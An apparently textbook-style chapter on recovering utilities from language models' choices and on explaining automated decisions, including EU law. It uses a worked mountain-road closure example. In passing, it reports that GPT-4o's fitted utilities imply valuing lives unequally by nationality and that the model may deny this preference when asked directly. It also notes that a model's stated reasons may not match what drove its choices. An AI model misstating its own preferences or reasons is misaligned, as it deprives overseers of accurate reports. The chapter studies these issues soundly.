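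She can now test a pair she hasn't used. The gap between open and closed implies that the model should pick the open road 91 per cent of the time, or about 18 times in 20. If it usually picks the closed road, its preferences form a circle and no utilities can reproduce them. Random answers would produce circles in a quarter of all triples, so a much lower rate shows that the answers have some order, but not what that order is. A model that always picked the outcome with the longer description would never produce a circle, and the fitted utilities would measure only the length of the description.

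In the next check, the analyst asks the model to choose between a certain convoy and a lottery with an even chance of an open or closed road. The lottery's expected utility is 0.683, so the model should pick it 56 per cent of the time, or about 11 times in 20. If it picks the lottery only eight times, its choices imply a utility of 0.271 for the lottery, which looks like risk aversion. But a model that followed expected utility exactly would pick the lottery eight times or fewer in about 11 per cent of such tests, so the analyst needs more answers or more lotteries.

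This method measures utility in units of the noise in the model's answers, so it can't determine the size of a preference when the answers never vary. If the model prefers a closed road to an avalanche in all 20 answers, the avalanche could be moderately worse or catastrophically worse. The analyst can narrow this down by raising the chance of an avalanche on the open road until the model chooses opening and closing equally often. If that happens at 0.04, the avalanche's utility is about −32.8, because $0.96\times1.366+0.04\times(-32.8)$ is approximately 0. This calculation assumes that the model values lotteries at their expected utility, so the same lottery can't also test that assumption.

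### Five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to 18 open-source and five proprietary language models. Their 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. These outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so a program chose which pairs to ask about, favouring those with similar utilities in the current fit and outcomes with few comparisons so far. For most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options and told the model to answer only "A" or "B".

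Larger models had more definite preferences, and for the largest, the chance that preferences among three randomly chosen options formed a cycle fell below 1 per cent. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately, and the researchers call them an "increasingly accurate global explanation". The gap between a lottery's fitted utility and its expected utility also shrank with model size, both when the question stated the probabilities and when the model had to judge them, as with a future election.

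*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the fitting on seven newer models, with separate fits for outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, and none of the 28 fits scored below 88.9 per cent.

These scores are good, but they count only which option the model usually picks. They therefore test the order of the utilities but not the distances between them, which also affect decisions under risk. The unseen choices are new pairs drawn from the same list of outcomes. The Thurstone model gives each outcome its own mean and variance, so 500 outcomes need 1,000 parameters, and the fit can't predict choices involving an outcome outside that list.

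A formula can fill some of these gaps. For quantities of a single good, such as lives saved in a given country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

where $N$ is the quantity of good $X$. Two numbers then cover every quantity. From such curves they calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the same model may deny such a preference if someone asks it outright, so fitted utilities can reveal something that a model's description of itself leaves out. The ratio is sensitive to error, however. If both curves have a slope of 1, a ratio of ten means that their constants differ by 2.3. An error of 0.3 in that difference would put the ratio as low as 7.4 or as high as 13.5. The researchers also dropped any good that the curve fitted badly, so the published ratios cover only the cases where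 the formula worked.

### Do the utilities predict anything else?

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance if there are many paintings, but it leaves many answers unexplained. A much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, did so 36.6 per cent of the time. Training this model to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, but afterwards its open answers were the highest-utility option only 30.0 per cent of the time.

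Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model works harder for outcomes it prefers. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. In one version, if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model ranked highly. In the other, the sponsor would fund one it ranked low. Judges who did not know which was which preferred the text written for the highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval of 48.7 to 53.6. Urging the model to do well produced the better text in 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so the judges could detect an improvement.

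This is strong evidence against treating the fitted utilities as motives. It is weaker evidence against using them to predict decisions, since the quality of an essay is not a choice between outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman report that Katarina Slama and colleagues found a similar division in 2026, with models' preferences matching their donation advice and refusals but having mixed or no effects on task performance. An authority that wants to predict a model's decisions about closures should therefore test the utilities on such decisions, presented as the model will receive them.

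### Wording, order and the form of the question

Changing how the questions were presented made little difference to the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and placed the questions in long software logs. The utilities from the different versions of the questions remained highly correlated.

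The order of the options mattered more. When GPT-4o had to choose between \$3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. It always took the money when the amount was \$10,000, and always took the car when it was \$1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always pick A" as the model's way of expressing indifference. They average the answers from both orders to get a 50–50 preference, which improves the fit for a wide range of models. But a bias towards the first option would produce the same pattern, because it too would change the choice only when the preference was weak. The interpretation makes little practical difference to the road authority. If its standard question always lists "leave open" first, a model with this habit leaves the road open on every borderline morning, while the fitted utilities predict that it will do so about half the time.

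Changing the type of question can alter the recovered preferences even more. Many programs ask a language model to estimate what a person would pay for something, then use the answers as utilities. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk et al., 2026) tests whether such answers agree with each other. In an invented example, one flight costs \$220 and another \$360. Asked about each flight separately, the model estimates that a traveller would pay up to \$400 for the first and \$510 for the second. Those answers leave the traveller \$180 and \$150 better off, so the second flight would have to be \$30 cheaper to be as good. Asked to compare the two directly, the model answers that the second could cost \$20 more and still be as good, which makes the second flight the better choice instead of the first.

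Ford and colleagues put 300 such questions about flights, apartments and hotels to each of six models, 15 times per question. They looked for the set of values that best matched all the answers, assuming only that each extra dollar of price lowers an offer's value by one dollar. The typical remaining error was 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9 to 44.9 per cent for hotels. Separate valuations and direct comparisons disagreed by more than chance in 42 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The two methods clearly favoured opposite offers in one of 48 cases for GPT-5.5 and six of 48 for Claude Opus 4.8.

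These questions concerned the preferences of a person described in the prompt, so the results don't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues, who used only choices between two options. Ford and colleagues also note that people are inconsistent, and that their study did not measure whether the models are more so. Still, a utility function recovered from one type of question may explain only the answers to that type.

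One response is to fit many types at once. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a single utility function for fifteen kinds of choice task and compares the result with preferences inferred from strategic interactions. It treats mistakes as part of the decision rule. In a standard rule of this kind, the chance of choosing option $i$ from $m$ options is

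$$P(i)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{\beta u_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta u_j}}+\frac{\varepsilon}{m}$$

where $\beta$ is how decisively the model follows its utilities and $\varepsilon$ is the share of answers in which it ignores them and picks at random. With two options and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the model picks even a disastrous option 5 per cent of the time. On a day with 500 vehicles and an avalanche probability of 0.2, closing the road is better by 440, so such lapses would cost 22 on average. A table of utilities alone would not warn the duty officer about them.

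### Two kinds of model, two attitudes to risk

Language models also differ from each other in how they handle risk. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles, all built from three basic pairs. They varied the order of the gambles, whether the results were gains or losses, and whether the odds were given as stated probabilities or as a list of 20 or 100 past results. Their benchmark was a hypothetical agent that always maximises expected payoff.

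The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which developers train to reason through problems, correlated with the benchmark at 0.86 to 1, while those of conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 correlated at below 0.5. The order of the gambles and the switch between gains and losses hardly affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones. Pairs of open models that differed mainly in their training showed the same contrast. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key cause.

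Neither group's choices closely matched people's. Claude Haiku came closest among the leading models, but its correlation with people's choices was only 0.42. People's choices had a correlation of 0.14 with the benchmark, which the researchers think is low because they picked gambles on which people tend to depart from the benchmark.

Replacing stated probabilities with past results moved every leading model away from the benchmark, the conversational models much further than the reasoning ones. Most of the open reasoning models also moved a long way. A rule that an analyst fits to questions about "a 6 per cent chance of an avalanche" may therefore fail if the authority later supplies a log of previous winters instead. Some of the difference may arise because the results in a short list can differ from the true odds. A gamble that pays out 70 per cent of the time could easily pay out 15 times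 in 20. Consistent with this, many models came closer to the benchmark with 100 past results than with 20.

### When asking for a reason changes the choice

Ge and colleagues also compared asking models for a choice alone, with a one-sentence explanation, and with a mathematical explanation. Asking for an explanation changed what many models chose. A one-sentence explanation brought most of them closer to maximising expected payoff, but a mathematical one often undid part of the improvement. Claude Haiku moved away from maximising expected payoff with either kind of explanation. GPT-5.1's and DeepSeek-R1's choices barely changed, but two other reasoning models' choices changed considerably when they had to give a mathematical explanation.

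*Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found something similar for choices between sooner and later rewards. Asking a model to list the relevant considerations before it chose brought its estimated patience closer to that of people. Mazeika and colleagues allowed only a letter as an answer, so the utilities they estimated describe models that choose without writing out reasons. A model that first reasons at length may follow a different rule.

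This matters for any explanation a model gives of its own decisions. Suppose the road model closes the road in 12 of 20 runs on a given forecast when it gives only a decision, but in 17 of 20 when it must add a sentence of explanation. An auditor who asks for reasons after a disputed morning is then examining a system that closes the road much more often than the one that made the decision. The authority can avoid this by requesting an explanation every morning and keeping it with the decision. It can also run the model on the same forecasts with and without the request and publish the difference.

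Ge and colleagues did not separate cases in which the model explains before choosing from cases in which it chooses first. If the decision comes first, the words of the explanation can't have influenced it, although the request for an explanation still could have. An unchanged choice also doesn't show that the explanation is true, as with the *Frogger* program that imitated players' remarks. The analyst can test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites. If the model writes that it closed the road because the avalanche probability was above 4 per cent, she can lower only that forecast, to 3 per cent, and see whether the model opens the road.

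### What a simple model gains and loses

The analyst also has to decide how many numbers her fitted rule may use. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, compares models that have a few meaningful numbers with flexible ones that predict well but are hard to interpret. Her simplest model of risk uses a single number, $\alpha$. It values a lottery that pays $z_i$ with probability $p_i$ at the certain amount

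$$\Bigl(\sum_i p_i z_i^{\alpha}\Bigr)^{1/\alpha}$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, the lottery is worth its average. Below 1, the chooser is risk averse. (Economists usually call this constant relative risk aversion, though Liang labels it constant absolute risk aversion.)

Suppose a language model treats an even chance of £300 or nothing as equivalent to a certain £75. Then $\alpha$ must be 0.5, which is easy to understand and apply to other lotteries. For instance, it predicts that the model will value a 10 per cent chance of £300 at £3. If the model instead values that lottery at £12, the rule is wrong, and no other value of $\alpha$ fits both answers.

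The analyst can repair the fit by assuming that the model distorts probabilities. If it treats 10 per cent as 20 per cent but leaves 50 per cent alone, $\alpha=0.5$ fits both answers exactly. But so does $\alpha=1$, with 10 per cent treated as 4 per cent and 50 per cent as 25 per cent. The model is risk averse and overweights small chances under the first explanation, but is neutral about money and underweights its chances of winning under the second. More lotteries with a single prize would not distinguish the two explanations, but one with two prizes could. For an even chance of £300 or £100, if the lower prize receives whatever weight the higher one does not, the first explanation implies a value of £187 and the second £150.

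Liang describes two measures for this trade-off. Completeness compares a model's error with that of a naive guess and that of the best possible prediction. If the naive guess has an error of 40 and the best possible prediction has an error of 10, a model with an error of 20 has closed two-thirds of the gap. Restrictiveness tests whether the model could have failed, by fitting it to randomly generated patterns of behaviour. A score of 0 means that the model can fit any pattern, and a score of 1 means that it fits random patterns no better than a simple baseline. Prospect theory, which allows for misjudged probabilities and treats gains and losses differently, predicts people's valuations of two-outcome lotteries very well. But its restrictiveness on such lotteries is only 0.28, so a good fit is weak evidence that its account of the behaviour is right.

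Simple models may also predict better in new situations. In research that Liang reviews, flexible algorithms predicted human choices under risk more accurately within one dataset, but economic models did better on different lotteries. If the same is true for language models, an authority that expects some unusual mornings has a reason to accept a rule that fits ordinary mornings slightly less well.

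The results of Ge and colleagues show that a formula can fit choices well even when its parameter values have little meaning. They fitted four parameters for each model, including one for risk attitude (1 is neutral, lower is averse) and one for the treatment of probabilities (1 is accurate, lower exaggerates small chances). With stated probabilities, these two values were 0.87 and 0.81 for GPT-5.1, and 1.33 and 1.16 for the open model Olmo-3-7B-Think. Taken literally, GPT-5.1 is risk averse and Olmo-3-7B-Think is risk seeking, yet both belong to the group that resembles the payoff maximiser, and both fits are almost perfect. For the human participants, one version of the formula gave 0.87 and 0.79, while another fitted about as well with 0.04 and 0.13. With only three basic pairs of gambles, many sets of values lead to the same choices. Ge and colleagues advise readers to rely on broad comparisons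 instead of the exact values.

### Letting the language model fill in the table

Instead of searching for hidden utilities, a designer can make the language model write numbers down and leave the decision to ordinary arithmetic. Jansen and Pehlke (2025), in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, propose this for several standard methods of analysis. In one, the language model lists options and criteria, gives each criterion a weight and scores each option on each criterion. A conventional program then adds up the weighted scores. Several copies of the language model can take the parts of different stakeholders, and the system merges their lists before they assign weights and scores. For the road, the result might look like this:

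| | Safety (weight 0.5) | Access (weight 0.3) | Cost (weight 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave open | 2 | 10 | 9 | 5.8 |
| Convoy | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6.6 |
| Close | 10 | 2 | 4 | 6.4 |

Anyone can check that the convoy has the highest score and see how small its lead is. If the weight on safety rises from 0.5 to more than 0.525 and the weight on access falls by the same amount, the decision changes to closing the road. A villager who disagrees with the score of 2 for access under "close" can change it and recalculate. None of these checks is possible with a bare recommendation, and they don't depend on whether the language model can describe its own reasoning.

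But we can't tell from the table why safety has a weight of 0.5 and not 0.55, and here that difference decides the outcome. If the language model adds that safety is the most important criterion, that is consistent with both numbers. Jansen and Pehlke acknowledge this limit by drawing an "Explainability Barrier" between the language model, whose reasoning remains opaque, and the open calculation above it. They report that their system reproduced key elements of human reasoning in cases that included a real investment decision, but we can't tell from a sensible result where the inputs came from. Given the findings of Ford and colleagues, a different type of question might have produced different numbers.

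Jansen and Pehlke suggest using statistics to find scores on which the stakeholder agents disagree. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is only weak evidence that a score is right, because copies of one language model can share the same error. Adding a different model helps only partly. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have similar utilities, perhaps because developers train them on overlapping text.

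The form of the table can also introduce errors. In the risk-management version, each agent rates the probability and impact of every risk, possibly as low, medium or high, and the system combines the ratings into a score. Suppose the system counts the ratings as 1, 2 and 3 and multiplies them. A 1 per cent chance of losing 500 is low in probability and high in impact, so it scores 3. A 60 per cent chance of losing 1 is high in probability and low in impact, so it also scores 3. The calculation is open, but it wrongly ranks the two risks as equal when their expected losses are 5 and 0.6.

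A designer can at least make it harder for the language model to choose an option first and then supply numbers to match. She can ask for the weights before it sees the options, have it score each option in a separate session, and compare the highest-scoring option with the one it recommends when asked directly. The authority can also replace the most important numbers by setting the weights itself and taking the avalanche probability from a forecaster whose record it can check, leaving the language model to suggest options and criteria. Even then, if the language model never suggests a convoy, the table will omit it, and checking the totals for the other two options won't reveal the omission.

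## Judging whether an explanation is good enough

The road authority now has four explanations for its closures: the sum for a single morning, the loss table, a formula for the threshold, and short rules that are right on most days. Whether any of them is good enough depends on what the authority owes its readers and what they can do with it. European law gives some people a right to an explanation, and a court recently ruled on what that explanation must contain.

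### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, requires a company to give a person "meaningful information about the logic involved" when it makes a decision entirely by automated means that significantly affects her. Under Articles 13 and 14, the company must provide this information when it collects her data or obtains them from someone else. Usually no decision has been made yet, so the information can only be a global explanation, one that describes the system in general. Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask for the same information later, typically after a decision has gone against her.

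The leading ruling on those words is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". That explanation suggested a good rating, which contradicted the assessment.

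The Court held that Article 15 gives a person a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. In a case like this one, a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

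For a system that maximises expected utility, this favours explanations that give thresholds over those that give sums. A sum over hundreds of outcomes would fully explain the decision but still fail the Court's test, while a statement of how much an input must change to alter the decision could pass.

Article 15 therefore requires both kinds of explanation, but the global part can contain little detail. "You would have passed with €200 more income a month" might satisfy a court, but the applicant would learn little from it about how the system treats people unlike her. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the advisory opinion that preceded the ruling, Richard de la Tour (2024) broadly agreed with a colleague that companies should generally disclose the factors they consider and the weight of each "on an aggregate level", which is a global explanation. He also thought that a person must be able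 to check that the stated criteria lead to the result. The Court's definition of meaningful information includes neither condition, although the Court did require Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had reached the actual result. Aggregate weights would also be a poor choice for some systems, such as the one in the convoy example, where the forecast had an average weight of zero even though the decision depended entirely on it.

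Two limits matter for systems that separate probabilities from utilities. First, according to the Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude access when a trade secret is at stake. The second limit is on which company must explain what. In 2023 the Court held that a credit agency's probability score is an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it, so the customer can ask the agency how it calculated the probability. The agency's explanation need not reveal why the phone company demands such a high score for a contract worth €10 a month, because that depends on the phone company's own losses.

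Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a human takes the final decision. A person who considers that such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is mainly a right to a local explanation. The system's role may be the same in every case, but a description of it need not show how the system chooses.

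This right appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, but the date is open to dispute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), which covers the changes that the EU adopted in 2026, gives that date for the Act becoming generally applicable. It gives no separate date for Article 86, which is outside the postponed chapter. However, the rules that classify high-risk systems and set their requirements apply to the systems that Article 86 covers only from 2 December 2027, so an organisation could argue that it has no high-risk system until then.

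| Provision | What it requires | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | General information about the logic, when a company collects or obtains the data | Global |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The mechanism and the result, on request | Both |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Mainly local |

None of these provisions is likely to help the driver at the barrier. The road system uses a forecast and a vehicle count, not her personal data. Article 86 also exempts safety components in critical infrastructure, which includes road traffic. Her position would change if the authority used residents' medical records to allocate convoy places automatically, because the GDPR would then apply.

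### What people may be owed beyond the law

Several philosophers have argued that decision-makers owe people explanations even when no law requires them. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need to know the rules behind decisions about them so they can plan beforehand and contest decisions afterwards.

The part about planning supports global explanation in particular. A villager with a hospital appointment next week can't plan around an account of this morning's closure unless it also covers next week's forecast. She needs a behaviour-level explanation before the decision. To contest a closure, she has to compare the rule with the facts of that morning, so she needs both a global and a local explanation. If her complaint is about the rule itself, she also needs the loss table, because she can't judge whether a threshold of 0.04 is fair without knowing that it comes from a charge of 5 per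 vehicle.

People who know a rule can also exploit it, which is why the designers of the care robot withheld from the robot any information about which requests were urgent. Nobody can exploit an avalanche forecast, but a credit applicant might change a number that the agency uses without becoming any more likely to pay her bills. The argument from planning is therefore stronger when the inputs are hard to manipulate, or when the decision-maker wants people to change them.

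David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that anyone who makes decisions about other people owes them proper consideration, and that relying on an opaque system can violate this duty. An official who closes the road on a system's advice, with no idea which factors it uses, can't know whether anyone has considered the patients who need the hospital.

On this argument, the official has to understand the system even if no villager asks about it. The argument also supports global explanation, because an authority that installs the system makes the decisions for thousands of mornings at once. The authority has to check beforehand that the objective includes access to the hospital and gives it more weight when the helicopter is grounded, which requires an objective-level explanation. Publishing the closing threshold would help villagers plan but would do almost nothing to fulfil the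 duty of consideration.

Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen doubt that current explanations of machine decisions guide people's actions or show the real reasons behind a decision. They mainly criticise the practice of explaining an opaque model afterwards with a simpler one.

In the road example, the explanation that best guides a driver differs from the one that gives the real reason for a closure. The short rule with two thresholds is a useful guide because it is right on most days, but the system doesn't use it to decide any closure. The real reason for this morning's closure is the comparison of 30 with 20, which won't help the driver tomorrow. Babic and Cohen's criticism has little force against a loss table that the system uses in its calculations. It is much more serious for utilities that an analyst has fitted to a language model's choices, because those utilities can match the choices without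 having produced them.

John Zerilli prefers to explain machine decisions in terms of beliefs and goals, as people usually explain each other's. This suits a system that maximises expected utility, because its probabilities serve as beliefs and its utilities as goals. The goals are the same for every decision, so his view supports a global explanation at the level of the objective. It gives less support to behaviour-level explanation. But goals alone rarely predict decisions, so a villager who accepts Zerilli's view can reasonably ask for the threshold too.

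### Can a reader predict the next decision?

Dun & Bradstreet's account failed the easiest test, because it suggested the opposite of the decision it was meant to explain. A harder test is whether an explanation helps readers predict decisions in cases they haven't seen. The analyst gives one group of duty officers the explanation, shows them the forecast and traffic for 20 other mornings, and asks whether the road will close on each. A second group answers without the explanation, because officers may be able to predict many of the closures from experience alone.

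The score means little without a baseline. On the mix of days that the analyst used earlier to compare short rules, the system closes the road 69 per cent of the time. An officer who always answered "closed" would get about 14 of the 20 right on average, and 18 or more about 3 per cent of the time by luck. If the analyst picks ten open mornings and ten closed ones, always answering "closed" scores only 10.

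The measured agreement also depends on which traffic levels are tested. The short rule closes the road when the forecast is above 0.12 if there are fewer than 50 vehicles, and above 0.027 otherwise. It agrees with the system 97 per cent of the time on days with 20, 100 or 500 vehicles. With 40 vehicles, the system's threshold is 0.07, so the rule wrongly leaves the road open whenever the forecast is between 0.07 and 0.12. If forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 0.2, the rule agrees with the system only 75 per cent of the time on such days, and the average regret is 1.25 instead of 0.09. An officer who had learned the rule perfectly would therefore do very well in a test on the three original traffic levels but badly on a day with 40 vehicles.

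She should also know when to distrust the explanation. To test this, the analyst can ask her, before she learns the answers, to mark the mornings when the rule might be wrong. An officer who marks every morning will catch every error, so the analyst has to count false alarms as well. Suppose the rule fails on five of the 20 mornings and she marks six, including four of the failures. She has caught most of the errors, but with two unnecessary calls to the engineer.

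A sentence such as "We have checked this rule only for 20, 100 and 500 vehicles" would make this much easier. The recipe $n(p-0.02)>2$ doesn't need this warning as long as the system has only two options, because it reproduces the decision at every level of traffic. But the officer has to multiply to use it. The test should therefore take place in the conditions in which she will use the explanation, since a rule she can apply with a calculator and half an hour to spare may be useless to her before dawn.

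### What an explanation is worth

A reader may predict well and still gain nothing, if her own decisions don't depend on the prediction. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, therefore value an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. The evaluator states the reader's possible actions, the unknown state of the world, the probability of each state, and the utility $u(a,s)$ of action $a$ in state $s$. She then works out how well an ideal reasoner would do with a given piece of information $V$:

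$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

The ideal reasoner knows how often each value of $V$ occurs with each state. For every value $v$, it updates its beliefs correctly and takes the best action. Its average result is $R_V$, and no real person with the same information can do better on average. With no information, the best average result is $R_\varnothing$.

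Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner if it is calculated from the system's inputs and prediction and the reasoner already has both. With $X$ for the inputs, $\hat Y$ for the prediction and $Z$ for the explanation,

$$R_{X\cup\hat Y\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat Y}$$

Once the reasoner knows the inputs and the prediction, only one explanation is possible, so seeing the explanation can't change the reasoner's beliefs about the world or its best action. For the same reason, the prediction adds nothing if the reasoner has all the inputs the system used to calculate it.

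The proof assumes that the reader has already seen the inputs and knows how they relate to the state. A driver who hasn't seen the forecast learns something new from "The avalanche chance is 6 per cent", however good her reasoning. Real people also often don't know how the inputs relate to the state. Guo and colleagues describe people who can't extract everything the inputs contain, and others who have the right beliefs but choose badly. An explanation can help the first group if it is easier to use than the raw inputs, and the second by showing them when to trust the system's prediction. Someone with no idea how the inputs relate to the state, such as a visitor who has never seen the road before, would get no help from "The forecast mattered most". They need an explanation that contains direct information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

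A global explanation such as "With 100 vehicles, the road closes above 0.04" has no value by itself in this framework, because it is the same every evening and can't distinguish one evening from another. It teaches the relation between forecasts and closures, which the ideal reasoner knows from the start. Any value it has can appear only when the evaluator measures what real people do with it. Guo and colleagues similarly point out that a fixed statement of a model's accuracy may help people more than an explanation with more information about each case.

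Suppose a driver sees the published forecast each evening and decides whether to plan a trip. A trip is worth 10 if the road is open and −5 if it is closed, and staying at home is worth 0. There are 100 vehicles every day and forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 0.2, so the road is open on a fifth of days. She thinks the road closes only when the forecast is above 0.10, so she sets out on half of all days. She gains 10 on the fifth of days when the road is open and loses 5 on the three-tenths when she sets out and it is closed, for an average of 0.5 a day.

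The evaluator considers two explanations. The first gives the threshold of 0.04. The second shows only whether the day's forecast pushes the system towards closing compared with an average day, as the sign of a Shapley value would. The forecast does so when it is above 0.10.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Most that anyone could gain from the forecast | $R_X-R_\varnothing=2-0$ | 2 |
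| Most that anyone could gain from the sign alone | $R_Z-R_\varnothing=0.5-0$ | 0.5 |
| Most that the forecast could add to her present decisions | $R_X-R_{A}=2-0.5$ | 1.5 |
| Most that the sign could add to her present decisions | $R_{A\cup Z}-R_A=0.5-0.5$ | 0 |
| What she gains if she learns the threshold | $2-0.5$ | 1.5 |

In the table, $A$ stands for the driver's present decisions, which the ideal reasoner can use as information. The sign has some value for someone who knows nothing else, but it can't help the driver because she already sets out on exactly the days when it points towards an open road. The threshold has no value as a signal, but it gives her all the gain she was missing. If she misremembers it as 0.05, she also sets out on one day in 20 when the road is closed, and her gain falls from 1.5 to 1.25.

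The last row is what Guo and colleagues call the behavioural value. An evaluator can measure it by giving the explanation to a randomly chosen group and comparing their results with everyone else's. It is negative if the explanation makes decisions worse. It can exceed the largest gain in the first row if people without the explanation do worse than someone who has no information but chooses sensibly. In that case, telling them how often the road is open might help as much as any explanation.

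The result depends on the utilities, which differ between readers. A driver who loses 20 on a wasted trip should set out only if the chance of an open road is above two-thirds, whereas the driver in the example needs only a third. Where the utilities are unclear, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for a range of such cut-offs and reporting the worst case. An evaluator must also allow for information that readers have and the system lacks. A villager who can see fresh cracks in the snow might make better decisions than an ideal reasoner who has only the forecast. If her decisions are better than the inputs alone allow, the benchmark has to include them.

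### What readers have gained so far

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments in which people classified texts with help from an AI system. In one, participants had to recognise fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that most influenced the system's output raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95 per cent interval 7 to 13), and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11). Highlighting words at random raised it by 7 (3 to 10). Much of the improvement may therefore not have depended on which words the system used, which an experiment without random highlighting could not have shown.

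In the other experiment, participants judged whether reviews of books or beer were positive. None of the four kinds of explanation raised accuracy by more than about one point, and one lowered accuracy on the beer reviews by two. Guo and colleagues found that these explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own judgements lacked. They argue that the researchers could have predicted the disappointing result by first testing some participants without explanations. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which adding explanations did not significantly improve people's AI-assisted decisions.

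In another test, an auditor had to find out whether a company had trained a model on toxic comments. The explanations listed one to five features active inside the model. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but accuracy kept rising up to five, where it was 4 points higher than without an explanation. The auditor was a language model, so the result is weak evidence about people.

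All of these explanations were of individual cases. Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, compared local and global explanations directly. They recruited 50 people online and analysed the answers of 49. Each participant read about patients whom a decision tree had classified as being at risk of heart disease. A local explanation gave the rule that applied to the patient. A global explanation listed all the rules that led to a high-risk classification and then named the one that applied. Both types had easy and hard versions, and the hard versions used larger trees. Participants then selected the features that the system had used, and the researchers recorded the share of all features that each participant classified wrongly.

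| Explanation | Rated understanding (0 to 1) | Features classified wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Local, easy | 0.71 | 7% |
| Local, hard | 0.67 | 13% |
| Global, easy | 0.72 | 19% |
| Global, hard | 0.74 | 30% |

Participants rated global and local explanations about the same, but made significantly more errors about the global ones. They were rating the statement "I understand how the model would behave for another patient", but nobody asked them to predict the result for another patient, so the study doesn't show whether they were right. In the study of robots' ethical principles, participants had to predict a new case, but only one.

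The higher error rate is not a fair measure of how much harder global explanations are. The trees differed between the versions, and so did the correct answers, which were the features in one rule for a local explanation and every feature in the tree for a global one. A participant who read all the rules but named only the features that applied to the patient would have lost marks, even if she understood everything. The increase from 19 to 30 per cent is more informative, because both figures come from global explanations. It suggests that a longer list of rules is harder to absorb, although the hard versions also contained features that conflicted with the prediction, such as a healthy weight in a patient at high risk. The explanations introduced these features with "even if", and about half the participants or more left them out of their answers.

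Preferences varied a great deal. Sivaprasad and colleagues divided participants into three groups by their answers. Eleven people clearly preferred local explanations and 16 clearly preferred global ones, though those 16 criticised the wording. The other 22 rated global explanations highest but did not distinguish much between the types. All three groups made more errors with global explanations. More than four-fifths of the participants were between 18 and 30, and the patients they read about were at least 60, so people with a personal interest in the result might have read more carefully.

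### A checklist for the road

The authority is considering two explanations for its duty officers, the short rule and the recipe. For drivers, it is considering a notice each evening that gives the closing threshold for the next day's expected traffic. For 40 expected vehicles, the threshold would be 7 per cent.

1. What will the reader decide? The officer has to roster crews for any level of traffic. The driver has to decide only whether to travel tomorrow, so a threshold for one day is enough.
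2. Does the explanation give the right answer for the decision in question? With 100 vehicles and a forecast of 0.06, the rule, the recipe and the notice all give a closure, as they should.
3. Does it give the system's real reasons? The recipe follows exactly from the loss table. The short rule doesn't, so the authority should call it an approximation and publish the loss table beside it.
4. Can readers predict unfamiliar days? The test should include mornings with 40 vehicles, where the short rule often fails, and it should show whether officers can do the recipe's multiplication.
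5. Do readers know where it stops working? The recipe fails once the system can also send a convoy, and the notice fails if traffic turns out much heavier or lighter than expected. Both should include a warning.
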